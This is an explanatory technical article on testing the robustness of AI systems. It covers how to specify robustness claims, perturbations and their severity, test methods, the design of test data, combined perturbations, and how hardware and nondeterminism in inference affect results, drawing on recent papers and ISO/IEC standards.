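# Testing the Robustness of AI Systems: Test Conditions, Protocols, Monitoring and Reporting

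## What robustness is and what a test of it must specify

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep its performance acceptable when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A system can do very well on clean, typical data without being robust. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that answers questions about images. The model had to choose the name of an object marked by a red box in a photograph from four options. It chose correctly on 99 per cent of 1,000 clean photographs. They then added computer-generated fog and set its density by visibility, the distance at which a black target keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast. Accuracy was still 97 per cent at 62.5 metres, but it fell to 74 per cent at 15.6 metres and 38 per cent at 7.8 metres, and was no better than chance at 3.9 metres.

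The fog here is a perturbation, a defined change to an input or to the operating conditions, and its density is the severity. Whether the model is "robust to fog" depends on the severity and on how much loss is acceptable. It is robust at 62.5 metres if a loss of two percentage points is acceptable, but it is not robust at 7.8 metres.

### Accuracy, reliability, resilience and cybersecurity

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a given set of data. Robustness describes how accuracy, or another measure of performance, changes when conditions change. Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in robustness. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to language models in 24 variants, with rewordings, stray characters and changed settings. On a reading-comprehension dataset, gpt-oss-120b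 and gpt-oss-20b scored within one point of each other, but gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer across all variants for 78 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for gpt-oss-20b.

Reliability is broader than robustness and means performing as required over time. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), an ISO/IEC draft, cites a quality model that treats robustness as a component of reliability.

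Resilience is the capacity of the whole system to contain a failure and recover from it. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), robustness work changes the algorithm, while resilience work adds safeguards around it. A robust classifier can still read a road sign in fog. If the classifier fails, a resilient car detects the failure and slows down. The standards bodies also treat robustness and resilience separately, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, a separate project on assessing resilience, began in February 2026.

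Cybersecurity is the protection of a system, its data and its infrastructure against attackers. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker alters inputs to cause errors. This overlap is called adversarial robustness. Theft of a model's weights is a security failure, but it does not change the model's robustness.

### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Under a common informal definition, a model is robust when small changes in input cause only small changes in output. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that this does not specify which inputs and outputs matter or how small the changes must be. The paper divides the problem into "robustness of what", the performance that must hold, and "robustness to what", the changes it must withstand.

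The "of what" in a robustness claim depends on which errors matter. One of their examples is a filter that selects videos safe for children. It needs high precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also rejects some harmless videos. A shoplifting detector may instead need high recall, so that it catches most thieves, even if it raises false alarms. Suppose poor image quality makes both systems miss more of what they look for while their precision holds. The filter still does its job but the detector does not, although both have suffered the same loss of recall.

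According to Tamponi and colleagues, which changes matter for robustness depends on the use case, the data and the model. The use case covers the field, the task and the place where the system runs. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may not be for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The type of data determines the form a disturbance takes. Blur, noise and weather affect images, while typing errors, substituted words and changes of style affect text. The model matters because different designs are vulnerable to different changes. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, tends to raise accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

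Two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images illustrate this. One group looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, treated tampering as a plausible risk, and ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing on American ones. Both reported the same metric before and after the change, but neither result shows how well the model would handle the kind of change the other group tested. The data and models were broadly alike, so most of the difference between the tests came from the use case, particularly from what each group expected to go wrong.

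### Why "any circumstances" cannot be tested

The international standards use a much broader definition. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the definition is deliberately broad so that it also covers things such as hardware failure.

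This definition is harmless as a description of a field of study, but it cannot work as a criterion, because "any" covers all conditions and a test covers only a finite number. Read literally, it also denies robustness to every image classifier, so it cannot tell a good one from a bad one. In the densest fog that Fauzan and Surya tried, with a visibility of 1.95 metres, the models were about as accurate as on a blank grey picture, because the image no longer held any usable information. The definition also does not specify which performance counts or how much of it a system may lose.

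The 2021 report later calls for more precision. It rejects the goal that a network be "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained", because a network might be fully robust to new inputs from its own field and not at all robust to inputs from another. The report's improved goal limits the inputs to the same field and refers to a list of metrics, but it specifies no severity or pass mark, so two evaluators could apply it to the same network and reach opposite verdicts. The 2025 draft repeats the phrase "any circumstances" but supplies most of the missing detail. It requires an organisation to document the domain of use, the relevant unusual conditions and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour, and to set a threshold before the assessment.

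### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement that a named system keeps a stated behaviour, under stated conditions, to a stated threshold. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, argue that evaluators need such a claim before they can judge any evidence, since otherwise there is nothing definite for the evidence to support. Their account and the ISO/IEC draft together suggest seven parts:

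- the system under test, which is the exact version of the model or of the whole product around it (a result for a bare model does not cover an app that sharpens each image first);
- the required behaviour, for instance a correct answer, an unchanged answer, or an answer that moves only within a limit;
- the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions the developer intends the system for, with bounds on each attribute;
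- the perturbation and its severity, on a scale that other people can reproduce;
- the test environment: hardware, software, settings, and the simulator or site if there is one;
- the metric, such as accuracy or failure rate;
- the threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail.

The domain of use also determines which kind of robustness a test measures. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Noise from a cheap microphone is an unusual condition inside that domain, so coping with it is in-domain robustness. Austrian German is outside the domain. A developer may still test the recogniser on it so that users know what to expect, but doing so does not extend the product's domain to Austrian German.

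For the fog example, a full claim could read:

> Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct correctly names the object inside a red box, given four options, in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 everyday photographs when uniform synthetic fog cuts visibility to 62.5 metres. Each photograph shows a vehicle or other outdoor object, and the marked object fills 3 to 50 per cent of the picture. The model runs at 16-bit precision on a single RTX 5080 graphics card with PyTorch 2.11 and Transformers 5.19, receives images of at most 448 by 448 pixels, and always returns its most probable answer.

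Fauzan and Surya set no pass mark, so the 95 per cent is only an illustration. The model passes that mark with 97 per cent, but it fails if 62.5 metres is replaced with 15.6 metres.

A vaguer statement of severity would hide this. Many studies grade fog from 1 to 5 on the scale of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions. Fauzan and Surya calculated that these grades correspond to visibilities from roughly 110 down to 55 metres, and at all five grades their models' accuracy stayed within five points of its value on clean images. "Robust to fog up to the highest severity" would therefore be true of this model, but it would not help anyone who expects visibility of ten metres. The visibility figures are themselves uncertain, because the researchers estimated distances from single photographs and could not check the absolute scale.

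Changing the required behaviour can also reverse a verdict. At 7.8 metres the model usually answered wrongly when it had to choose among the four names. When the researchers added an option to say that the image was too unclear to decide, the model chose that option on 85 per cent of questions. It therefore falls far short of a claim that requires the right name, but can fail in at most 15 per cent of cases under a claim that also accepts a refusal. The ISO/IEC draft allows for claims of the second kind, in which the system detects a problem and hands control to an operator, and robustness begins to overlap with resilience.

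### Three families of method

ISO/IEC's 2021 report sorts the ways of gathering evidence into statistical, formal and empirical methods. Each supports a different kind of conclusion, and evaluators usually combine them.

Statistical methods measure performance on a reference dataset and again on data that represent the changed conditions. If the drop is small enough, the evaluator calls the system robust to that change. The fog experiment is an example. The result is a rate over many cases, such as a 3 per cent failure rate, with some margin of error. It applies only to data like those in the test, and it cannot be used to predict which photograph the system will get wrong next.

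Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a mathematically defined region, or find an input that violates it. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied them to classifiers of German speed-limit signs. It modelled haze by replacing each pixel value *x* with (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε runs from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a solid block of colour. An ordinary test checks only selected values of ε, whereas the proof covers every value from 0 up to a limit. For one image and one network that limit was 0.623, so no thinner haze of this form can change the network's classification of that image. Testing and proof gave the same limits on the 30 images tried, but this isn't guaranteed for other images. The proof also applies only to haze that follows the formula, and real haze thickens with distance, which the formula does not model.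 *DeepCert* ran the proofs on only two of its smallest networks, which were much less accurate than its best.

Proofs of this kind establish stability, meaning that the output does not change, but a stable output may still be worthless. In the DeepCert study, one type of sign seemed almost immune to haze because the networks gave that sign's label to a picture of solid haze.

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial. They show whether the system behaved satisfactorily in the situations tried, and another team may not be able to reproduce the result. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports field statistics for a system, drawn from drives in more than 60 countries. The system missed 0.72 per cent of signs in fog and 0.52 per cent in clear weather. It also missed fewer in heavy snow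 (0.27 per cent) than in clear weather, and fewer at night than by day, in part because signs reflect headlights. A laboratory test with synthetic snow would probably not have suggested this. But on real roads, speed, traffic and type of road vary along with the weather, so these figures describe how the system did on those drives and cannot isolate the effect of the fog.

### Why evidence about one perturbation does not carry over

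An evaluator cannot use any of the three families to infer robustness to rain from robustness to fog. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a bird-species classifier was right on about 78 per cent of clean photographs. At severity 3 of 5, its accuracy was 54 per cent after JPEG compression, 51 per cent in fog, 39 per cent with motion blur and 36 per cent with random noise. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), fog lowered the scores of 23 open video models by 8.7 points on average, but an obstructed pane of glass was the most damaging corruption for every model. Perturbations with the same name can also differ. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) shows that two programs applying "Gaussian blur" at level 1 produce visibly different pictures.

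Part of the explanation is that different perturbations destroy different information. Random noise alters an image from one pixel to the next, while fog washes out contrast over broad areas. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail copes better with noise but relies more on the broad contrasts that fog removes. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes this trade-off, in which improving performance on noise markedly worsens it in fog. But this explanation is incomplete. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training a network on noise with the same mix of coarse and fine variation as fog worsened its performance in fog.

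Comparisons between systems do not reliably carry over from one test condition to another either. Paterson and colleagues' most accurate network did best through most of the range of haze, but a related network did better when they changed the contrast. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested AugMix, a training method with strong results on standard corruption benchmarks, on traffic signs. In the heaviest rain, the network trained with AugMix scored 29.7 per cent, against 57.9 per cent for a network with no special training. They left out part of the original AugMix method, which may account for some of the shortfall.

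Robustness differs most between natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares versions of an image classifier with different internal capacity. Accuracy under common corruptions ranged from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent and rose with accuracy on clean images, while robustness to attack was low in every version. Robustness also depends on how severe the disturbance is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained for fog scored 0.496 out of 1 in the lightest fog and 0.093 in the densest.

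For language models, however, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that performance on a task explained 92.4 per cent of the variation in robustness across nine models and six datasets, and that the kind of variant they used mattered little. So results may carry over fairly well for light changes that preserve the meaning of a question. They measured whether answers stayed the same rather than whether they stayed correct, and they warn that the finding may not extend to strong attacks, changes of meaning or models that use tools.

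A system that handles each perturbation separately may still fail when they are combined. ISO/IEC's draft requires evaluators to test each perturbation singly wherever possible, and then to test meaningful combinations, so a classifier that has passed separate tests in fog and at dusk still needs a test in fog at dusk.

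## Describing the conditions and building the test data

To test a classifier in fog at dusk, a team first has to list fog and dusk as conditions, choose how dense the fog will be, and find or make the images. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a 2025 draft standard on statistical robustness tests, sets out how to do these steps in order. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026.

Under the draft, the developer begins at the planning stage by describing the domain of use, listing the perturbations the system should withstand, and justifying the range and intensity of each. During development, the team describes its data in more detail and adds any new risks it discovers, each with its own threshold. The team collects or builds test data and takes measurements only after these steps.

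### Writing a domain of use as bounded attributes

The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a neural network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is a property that people or instruments can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively. In the standard's example of a face-capture system, faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70 per cent of the face to be visible. Performance is best with the camera at face height and gets worse as the view moves above 30 degrees or below 20 degrees from straight on.

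Testers can use bounds like these to choose test inputs. Faces of 41 pixels and faces that are 71 per cent visible lie just inside the domain, where failures are more likely than in the middle. The same example contains phrases that nobody can test, such as the claim that the system handles partial occlusion "to some extent". A developer has to replace such phrases with numbers or named categories before testing.

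Non-numerical attributes, such as the words in a sentence or the links in a graph, also need limits. The number of possible texts is infinite, for example, but a developer can cap sentence length. Limits do not make exhaustive testing possible, however. The number of different 40 by 40 pixel colour images is finite, but it has 11,560 digits.

The description should also cover how often each condition occurs, because this affects how to interpret the results. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from a European telecommunications standards body, recommends weighting each test case by its probability of occurrence. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on 2 per cent of quiet recordings and 20 per cent of noisy ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it fails on 11 per cent. If only 5 per cent of real recordings are noisy, the weighted failure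 rate is 2.9 per cent. The weighted rate is a better guide to ordinary use, but people who always work in noisy places need the separate rates, because the recogniser would fail on 20 per cent of their recordings.

### Top-down and bottom-up lists

A developer can derive perturbations top-down, by dividing the domain into parts. For a self-driving car, ISO/IEC divides the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, and each of these can be divided again. A developer can also work bottom-up, starting with field data on failures and grouping them into kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed.

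The top-down route can only produce conditions that someone thinks of. ETSI warns that when a system operates in an open environment, its specification is not necessarily complete or even correct. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and several other universities, studied AI models that control a simulated robot arm. The models scored highly on a standard benchmark. But when the researchers removed the object that a model had to pick up, it still made the original grasping movement, and when they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, it moved in almost the same way. A tester who divided the scene into lighting, camera and objects might never have listed a missing object as a condition. These failures led the researchers to build a systematic suite of 42 perturbations in six groups.

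The bottom-up approach misses conditions that have not occurred yet and failures that nobody noticed. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested three programs that work out a camera's route from its video. With simple image corruptions, the older program, ORB-SLAM2, returned a usable route in only 37 of 63 attempts. The two newer programs, based on neural networks, always returned a route, but under more realistic corruptions it was often more than 100 metres off. A log of failures would record the missing routes from ORB-SLAM2, but it could easily omit the wrong routes from the other two.

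ISO/IEC's draft therefore recommends the top-down route at the planning stage, when there are no failures to study, and a bottom-up revision once development produces data.

### Inside and outside the domain

Each condition on the list falls inside or outside the domain of use. In ISO/IEC's example, a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany has to handle distant background voices and damaged audio files, which are unusual but belong to its domain. It also has to handle technical terms borrowed from English, because these are now part of German, though they are rare and sound different from other German words.

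A test can fall outside the domain even if every recording in it falls inside. Suppose the domain is defined as having equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80 per cent of a customer's speakers are male. This different mix may change overall performance. For dialects, the developer can choose one alternative domain, such as Austrian German, several, or every form of German outside the intended one.

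The table turns the draft's examples into a short list of test conditions. The severity scales and required results are illustrations.

| Test condition | Relation to the domain | Severity scale | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant speech in the background | Inside | Loudness relative to the speaker | Same transcript as without it |
| Technical terms from English | Inside | Share of borrowed words | Correct transcript |
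| More men than women among the speakers | Outside | Share of male speakers | Error rate within a set limit |
| Austrian German | Outside | None; a list of regions | Error rate reported to users |

The developer's wording of the domain determines which conditions fall inside it. If the description requires a studio microphone, noise from a cheap one falls outside the domain, and a failure caused by that noise is treated as information for users rather than counted against the product. A developer who rewrites the description after seeing the results can exclude almost any failure this way. Finalizing the description before the test prevents this, and publishing it lets buyers see how narrow the domain is.

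### Four kinds of expected behaviour

The list must also specify how the system should respond to each perturbation. ISO/IEC describes four properties that a test can check.

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. A tester can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence, or add a random web address at the end, and check whether a classifier gives the same label. The tester can check whether the label holds up to a given severity, or measure how severe the change can get before the label changes. Stability suits decisions such as classification, but ISO/IEC's 2023 standard advises against using it for chaotic systems, where small changes in input should produce large changes in output.

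Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. Testing it suits systems that estimate a quantity, where the output should change somewhat but not too much. A test can also check the direction of the change. If a tester adds a positive phrase to a product review, a sentiment classifier's confidence that the review is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount. A note in the 2023 standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when a change in input is informative. This contradicts the standard's definition of sensitivity, so a test plan should state the permitted change in numbers rather than rely on the term.

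Relevance concerns which parts of the input determine the output. If a network recognises a vehicle, a tester may check that the most influential pixels lie on the wheels and not on the road behind. This can expose a system that gets the right answer for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. But people have to judge whether the reason is acceptable, and experts can disagree. ISO/IEC suggests settling disagreements by a vote. Each analysis also covers only one input, so it supports only weak conclusions about the whole domain.

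Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. The tester defines a set of states and checks whether the system can reach them. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for instance, must never reach a collision. Sampling is a poor way to establish this because the sample may miss a few dangerous sequences, and their probability is hard to estimate. ISO/IEC therefore restricts statistical tests of reachability to systems with a small enough range of outputs.

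For systems that act over time, the list should also specify when the perturbation begins. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot controller LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of attempts when the researchers moved the receptacle for the object before the start, and in 29.2 per cent when they moved it during the task. With changes to the camera, the success rate was lower when the change came before the start (6.3 per cent) than when it came during the task (60.8 per cent).

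### Single perturbations and combinations

Evaluators test perturbations one at a time so that they can trace a loss of performance to its cause. They then test combinations, because performance under combined perturbations cannot be calculated from the separate results. Suppose a system passes 75 per cent of cases in fog and 75 per cent of the same cases at dusk. The share of cases that pass both tests could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if the system fails on different cases in each test, to 75 per cent, if it fails on the same ones. It would be 56 per cent if the failures were independent. None of these figures establishes how the system performs in fog at dusk.

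Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, compared the effects of single and joint changes on six controllers for a simulated robot arm. They took 400 starting situations and changed the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction. They applied each change alone, then the same six changes together. At the mildest severity, a controller called VLA-JEPA failed in 13 per cent of situations under the joint change. In three quarters of those failures, it had passed all six single tests.

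At medium severity, the controller OpenVLA-OFT passed every single-condition test but failed the combined test in 13.5 per cent of situations. In another 13.75 per cent, it failed at least one single-condition test but passed the combined one. The outcome therefore changed in more than a quarter of situations, but the overall success rate differed by only a quarter of a percentage point. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have concluded that combining the conditions made no difference.

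Chance may account for some of these reversals. VLA-JEPA and two other controllers generate their movements partly at random. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests on these three with a different random seed, the rates of reversal changed by less than three points. But random reversals would also occur at a steady rate, so this small change does not rule out chance. OpenVLA-OFT does not generate its movements randomly, which makes its result more convincing.

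The study also shows why single tests have to come first. A sixth controller, PredVLA, succeeded in only 1.2 per cent of situations under the mildest joint change. In the single tests, rewording the instruction was enough to bring its success rate close to zero, so the poor joint result is little evidence about the effect of combining changes.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) counts the tests for three perturbations, each with six severity levels from zero (no change) to five. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests: one with no perturbation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the order matters, as it can when a program blurs an image and then resizes it, the total is 916. With ten perturbations there are more than 60 million tests, even if the order is ignored.

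Pairwise sampling reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of levels occurs in at least one test. For example, three levels each of fog, light and lens condition give 27 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs. Each cell in this table is one test, and the entry gives the lens condition.

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | Clean | Wet | Dirty |
| Light fog | Wet | Dirty | Clean |
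| Dense fog | Dirty | Clean | Wet |

Each kind of lens appears once in every row and every column, so the tests pair it with every level of fog and every level of light. The same pattern reduces the 216 combinations in the larger example to 36 tests.

The method assumes that one or two perturbations are enough to trigger most failures. The table has no test with dense fog, night and a dirty lens together, which may be the worst case. It also has no test with only one perturbation, so it does not meet ISO/IEC's requirement to test each one separately. Adding the six single tests and the worst case brings the total to 16, which is still well below 27.

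Arif and colleagues propose testing only one and two perturbations at a time, training a small statistical model on the results, and using it to estimate accuracy with three or four. On five image and language tasks, the overall estimate was within 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the system under test. This makes it useful for finding weak regions. But it predicts a rate over many inputs, and Sawada and Kasahara's results show that many outcomes can change while the rate stays nearly the same.

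ISO/IEC asks only for "meaningful" combinations and leaves the choice to the evaluator. For example, *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, bases its six combinations on real situations, such as photography at night, a moving camera with a wet lens, and a hazy view over a long distance. In each combination, one main degradation is at the benchmark's usual strength and the others are milder, which avoids combining extremes that rarely occur together.

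### Three types of dataset and four ways to obtain them

ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes three types of test data. A common dataset is a single collection that resembles the data the system will receive in use, and the evaluator applies perturbations to it automatically during the test. Matched pairs contain a normal and an abnormal version of the same item, such as one sentence recorded with and without background noise. The two versions should differ only in the perturbation. The third type is two separate sets, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and source.

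Matched pairs give the clearest evidence about cause. If a test only checks whether the output changes, they also remove the need to label the correct answers. But real pairs are hard to find. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025), a study of programs that match the same part on different objects, used naturally degraded photographs that had no clean counterparts. It could therefore measure how well the programs did on these photographs, but not how much the degradation had reduced their performance.

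Separate sets are easier to collect, but they usually differ in more than one way. ISO/IEC requires the intended perturbation to be the main difference. This is difficult to ensure for X-rays from two hospitals, because the hospitals may differ in their patients, their machines and how their doctors label the images. According to *CNS-Bench* (2025), ImageNet-R, a collection of images of objects in artistic styles, also contains large changes of shape and perspective, so a drop in accuracy on it cannot be attributed to style alone.

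An evaluator can select suitable items from existing data, such as foggy frames from a fleet's recordings, or generate new items by hand or with a program. The evaluator can also search existing data for natural pairs, such as two photographs of the same junction in different weather, or transform existing items, for example by adding noise to a clean recording. Transformation is usually the cheapest way to make pairs, and it allows exact control of severity. ISO/IEC requires the organisation to document and justify the choice of method, including the selection criteria and any software.

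Generated and transformed data need a further check, because the change may make the task impossible or alter the correct answer. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the researchers reviewed all 1,648 altered robot tasks in six rounds and watched more than 82 hours of video. They corrected or removed tasks that the robot could not physically complete. Another check is to give people the same task. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people classify distorted photographs in 11,400 laboratory trials. If people can still name the object, the image must contain enough information to do so, and missing information does not explain a model's error.

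### Keeping test data independent of training data

A system trained on the test items may simply reproduce memorised answers. In its specification on AI testing, TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC (2025) defines test data as disjoint from the training data and from the data used to choose between models. This alone is a weak safeguard, because two neighbouring frames of a video are different files, but a model trained on one has practically been trained on the other. The draft on robustness also recommends that test data be "semantically" independent of training data as far as is practical. This means splitting video by whole journeys instead of frames, and speech by speaker.

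Training data can also contain the same kinds of perturbation as a test, even if it contains none of the test items. ImageNet-C, the set of corruptions mentioned earlier, tested models under unfamiliar conditions when they were trained on the mostly clean photographs of ImageNet. Models now train on billions of images from the web, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images like those in ImageNet-C. They also used a standard measure of distance between sets of images, which put ImageNet-C about 40 units from the web images and LAION-C, their own set of artificial distortions, about 70 units away.

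Models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity because some of the difficulty is by design. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a typical model could do no better than guess.

This kind of leakage invalidates only claims about conditions absent from the model's training data. A developer who claims that a car's camera works in fog should train it on foggy scenes, and may then test it on different ones. To test performance in unfamiliar conditions, Li and colleagues had to invent distortions such as mosaics of small pictures and chequerboards of light and dark. Cars won't encounter these on the road, so a good score on LAION-C is evidence of general adaptability but weak evidence of performance in any particular domain of use.

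### Whether synthetic corruptions predict natural failures

Most robustness test data are synthetic, so their value depends on whether they lead to the same conclusions as data that changed naturally. Earlier benchmarks used either synthetic or natural changes. ImageNet-C, from 2019, has 19 synthetic corruptions at five severities. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C cannot capture interactions between corruptions because it applies them one at a time. WILDS, from 2021, contains datasets with natural changes, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera.

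*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared how models perform on synthetic and real corruptions. The researchers tested many models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear images. They used synthetic corruptions at severity 3 of 5 and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Averaged over all corruptions, synthetic and real performance had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly. The researchers concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing models.

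The results for single conditions do not support such a general conclusion. The correlation between synthetic and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between synthetic changes of brightness and real night. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between models that one measure accounts for, about 75 per cent for snow and 12 per cent for fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Even a high correlation shows only that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and the losses may still differ in size.

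Thomas and colleagues found that the choice between two systems can depend on how the test images are corrupted. They compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two neural programs that estimate a camera's route. With simple changes to the image, DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that depended on distance, such as fog that thickens further away, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons. On real drives, DROID-SLAM did better in rain and in winter, as tests with combined synthetic effects had predicted. On a real evening drive, DPVO did better, although DROID-SLAM had done better in the synthetic test.

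This evidence is limited, however, because Thomas and colleagues had one real drive for each condition, on different routes, and even in clear weather the better program varied from route to route. The evening reversal may therefore be due to the route rather than the light, and the same doubt applies to the two agreements. Their results also undermine the severity scale, since DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as synthetic rain increased from level 1 to level 5.

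*Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* reports more encouraging results. The two training methods that did best on synthetic distortions also did best on naturally degraded photographs, but the better of the two, which the researchers developed themselves, beat ordinary training by less than two points on those photographs.

Thomas and colleagues recommend testing first with simple image changes, which screen for many problems with little effort, then with physically realistic simulations, and finally with natural recordings. Natural recordings matter most where the synthetic version of a condition is known to be a poor guide. Based on Agnihotri and colleagues' figures, a developer could use synthetic snow to decide which of several street-scene models to take further, but would need recordings of real fog to make the same choice for fog.

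## Hardware, software and settings of the test environment

A drop in the score measures the effect of the perturbation only if nothing else changed between the normal run and the perturbed one. Suppose a classifier scores 90 per cent on clear photographs on a workstation and 84 per cent on foggy ones on a car's chip. If moving to the chip alone would have lowered the score by two points, the fog accounts for only about four of the six points lost.

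Test runs can differ in model version, arithmetic precision, hardware, software libraries, the number of inputs processed together, random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator), and limits on time and memory. With language models, the evaluator also has to fix the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each word), the system prompt (which holds the developer's standing instructions), and any tools.

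Some settings change automatically. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the outputs of language models on different graphics processors (GPUs). One model's prompt template inserted the current date into the system prompt. When a round of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference. The researchers then kept the date constant. Mixing normal and perturbed inputs in a single run gives some protection against unnoticed changes, because they then affect the scores for both kinds of input about equally.

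### How the order of a sum can change an answer

The arithmetic can differ even when the model and prompt are the same. Computers store most numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an example in which 1,230 and 23.4 add up to 1,253.4, but a format with three significant digits stores the sum as 1,250.

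This makes the result depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In a test with ordinary computer precision, Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

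A neural network adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and a GPU divides these sums among many small processors. How it divides them depends on the chip, the software and the amount of work. Low precision makes rounding coarser. For example, BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, stores 1.00012 as 1.

Such differences matter when two possible outputs are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model produced the same text in two setups up to a certain word. In one setup, the next word was "know", at 49.75 per cent against 43.91 per cent for "have". In the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable word, so the two texts diverged at that point. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so one changed word can lead to different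 reasoning and a different final answer. An image classifier produces only one label per picture, so rounding can change its output only when two labels are nearly tied.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words, but it does not fix the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this order varies because its parallel processes finish at different times. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though the processes run in parallel.

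The main cause, according to Thinking Machines, is the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software divides the sums differently for small and large batches because this is faster. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. An evaluator can fix the batch size on a private machine but not on a public service.

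Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". In total, the model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times. When the researchers replaced the standard operations with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement operations are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

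No answer about Feynman made up more than 7.8 per cent of the total, so two runs of the same unaltered prompt would match less than 8 per cent of the time. A test of stability that compared whole texts would therefore report instability in more than nine out of ten cases, even without typing errors. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by comparing only the final answers, and they can measure what remains by running the unaltered prompts twice. If 6 per cent of final answers change between those two runs and 9 per cent change when the prompts contain typing errors, most of the apparent instability does not come from the typing errors.

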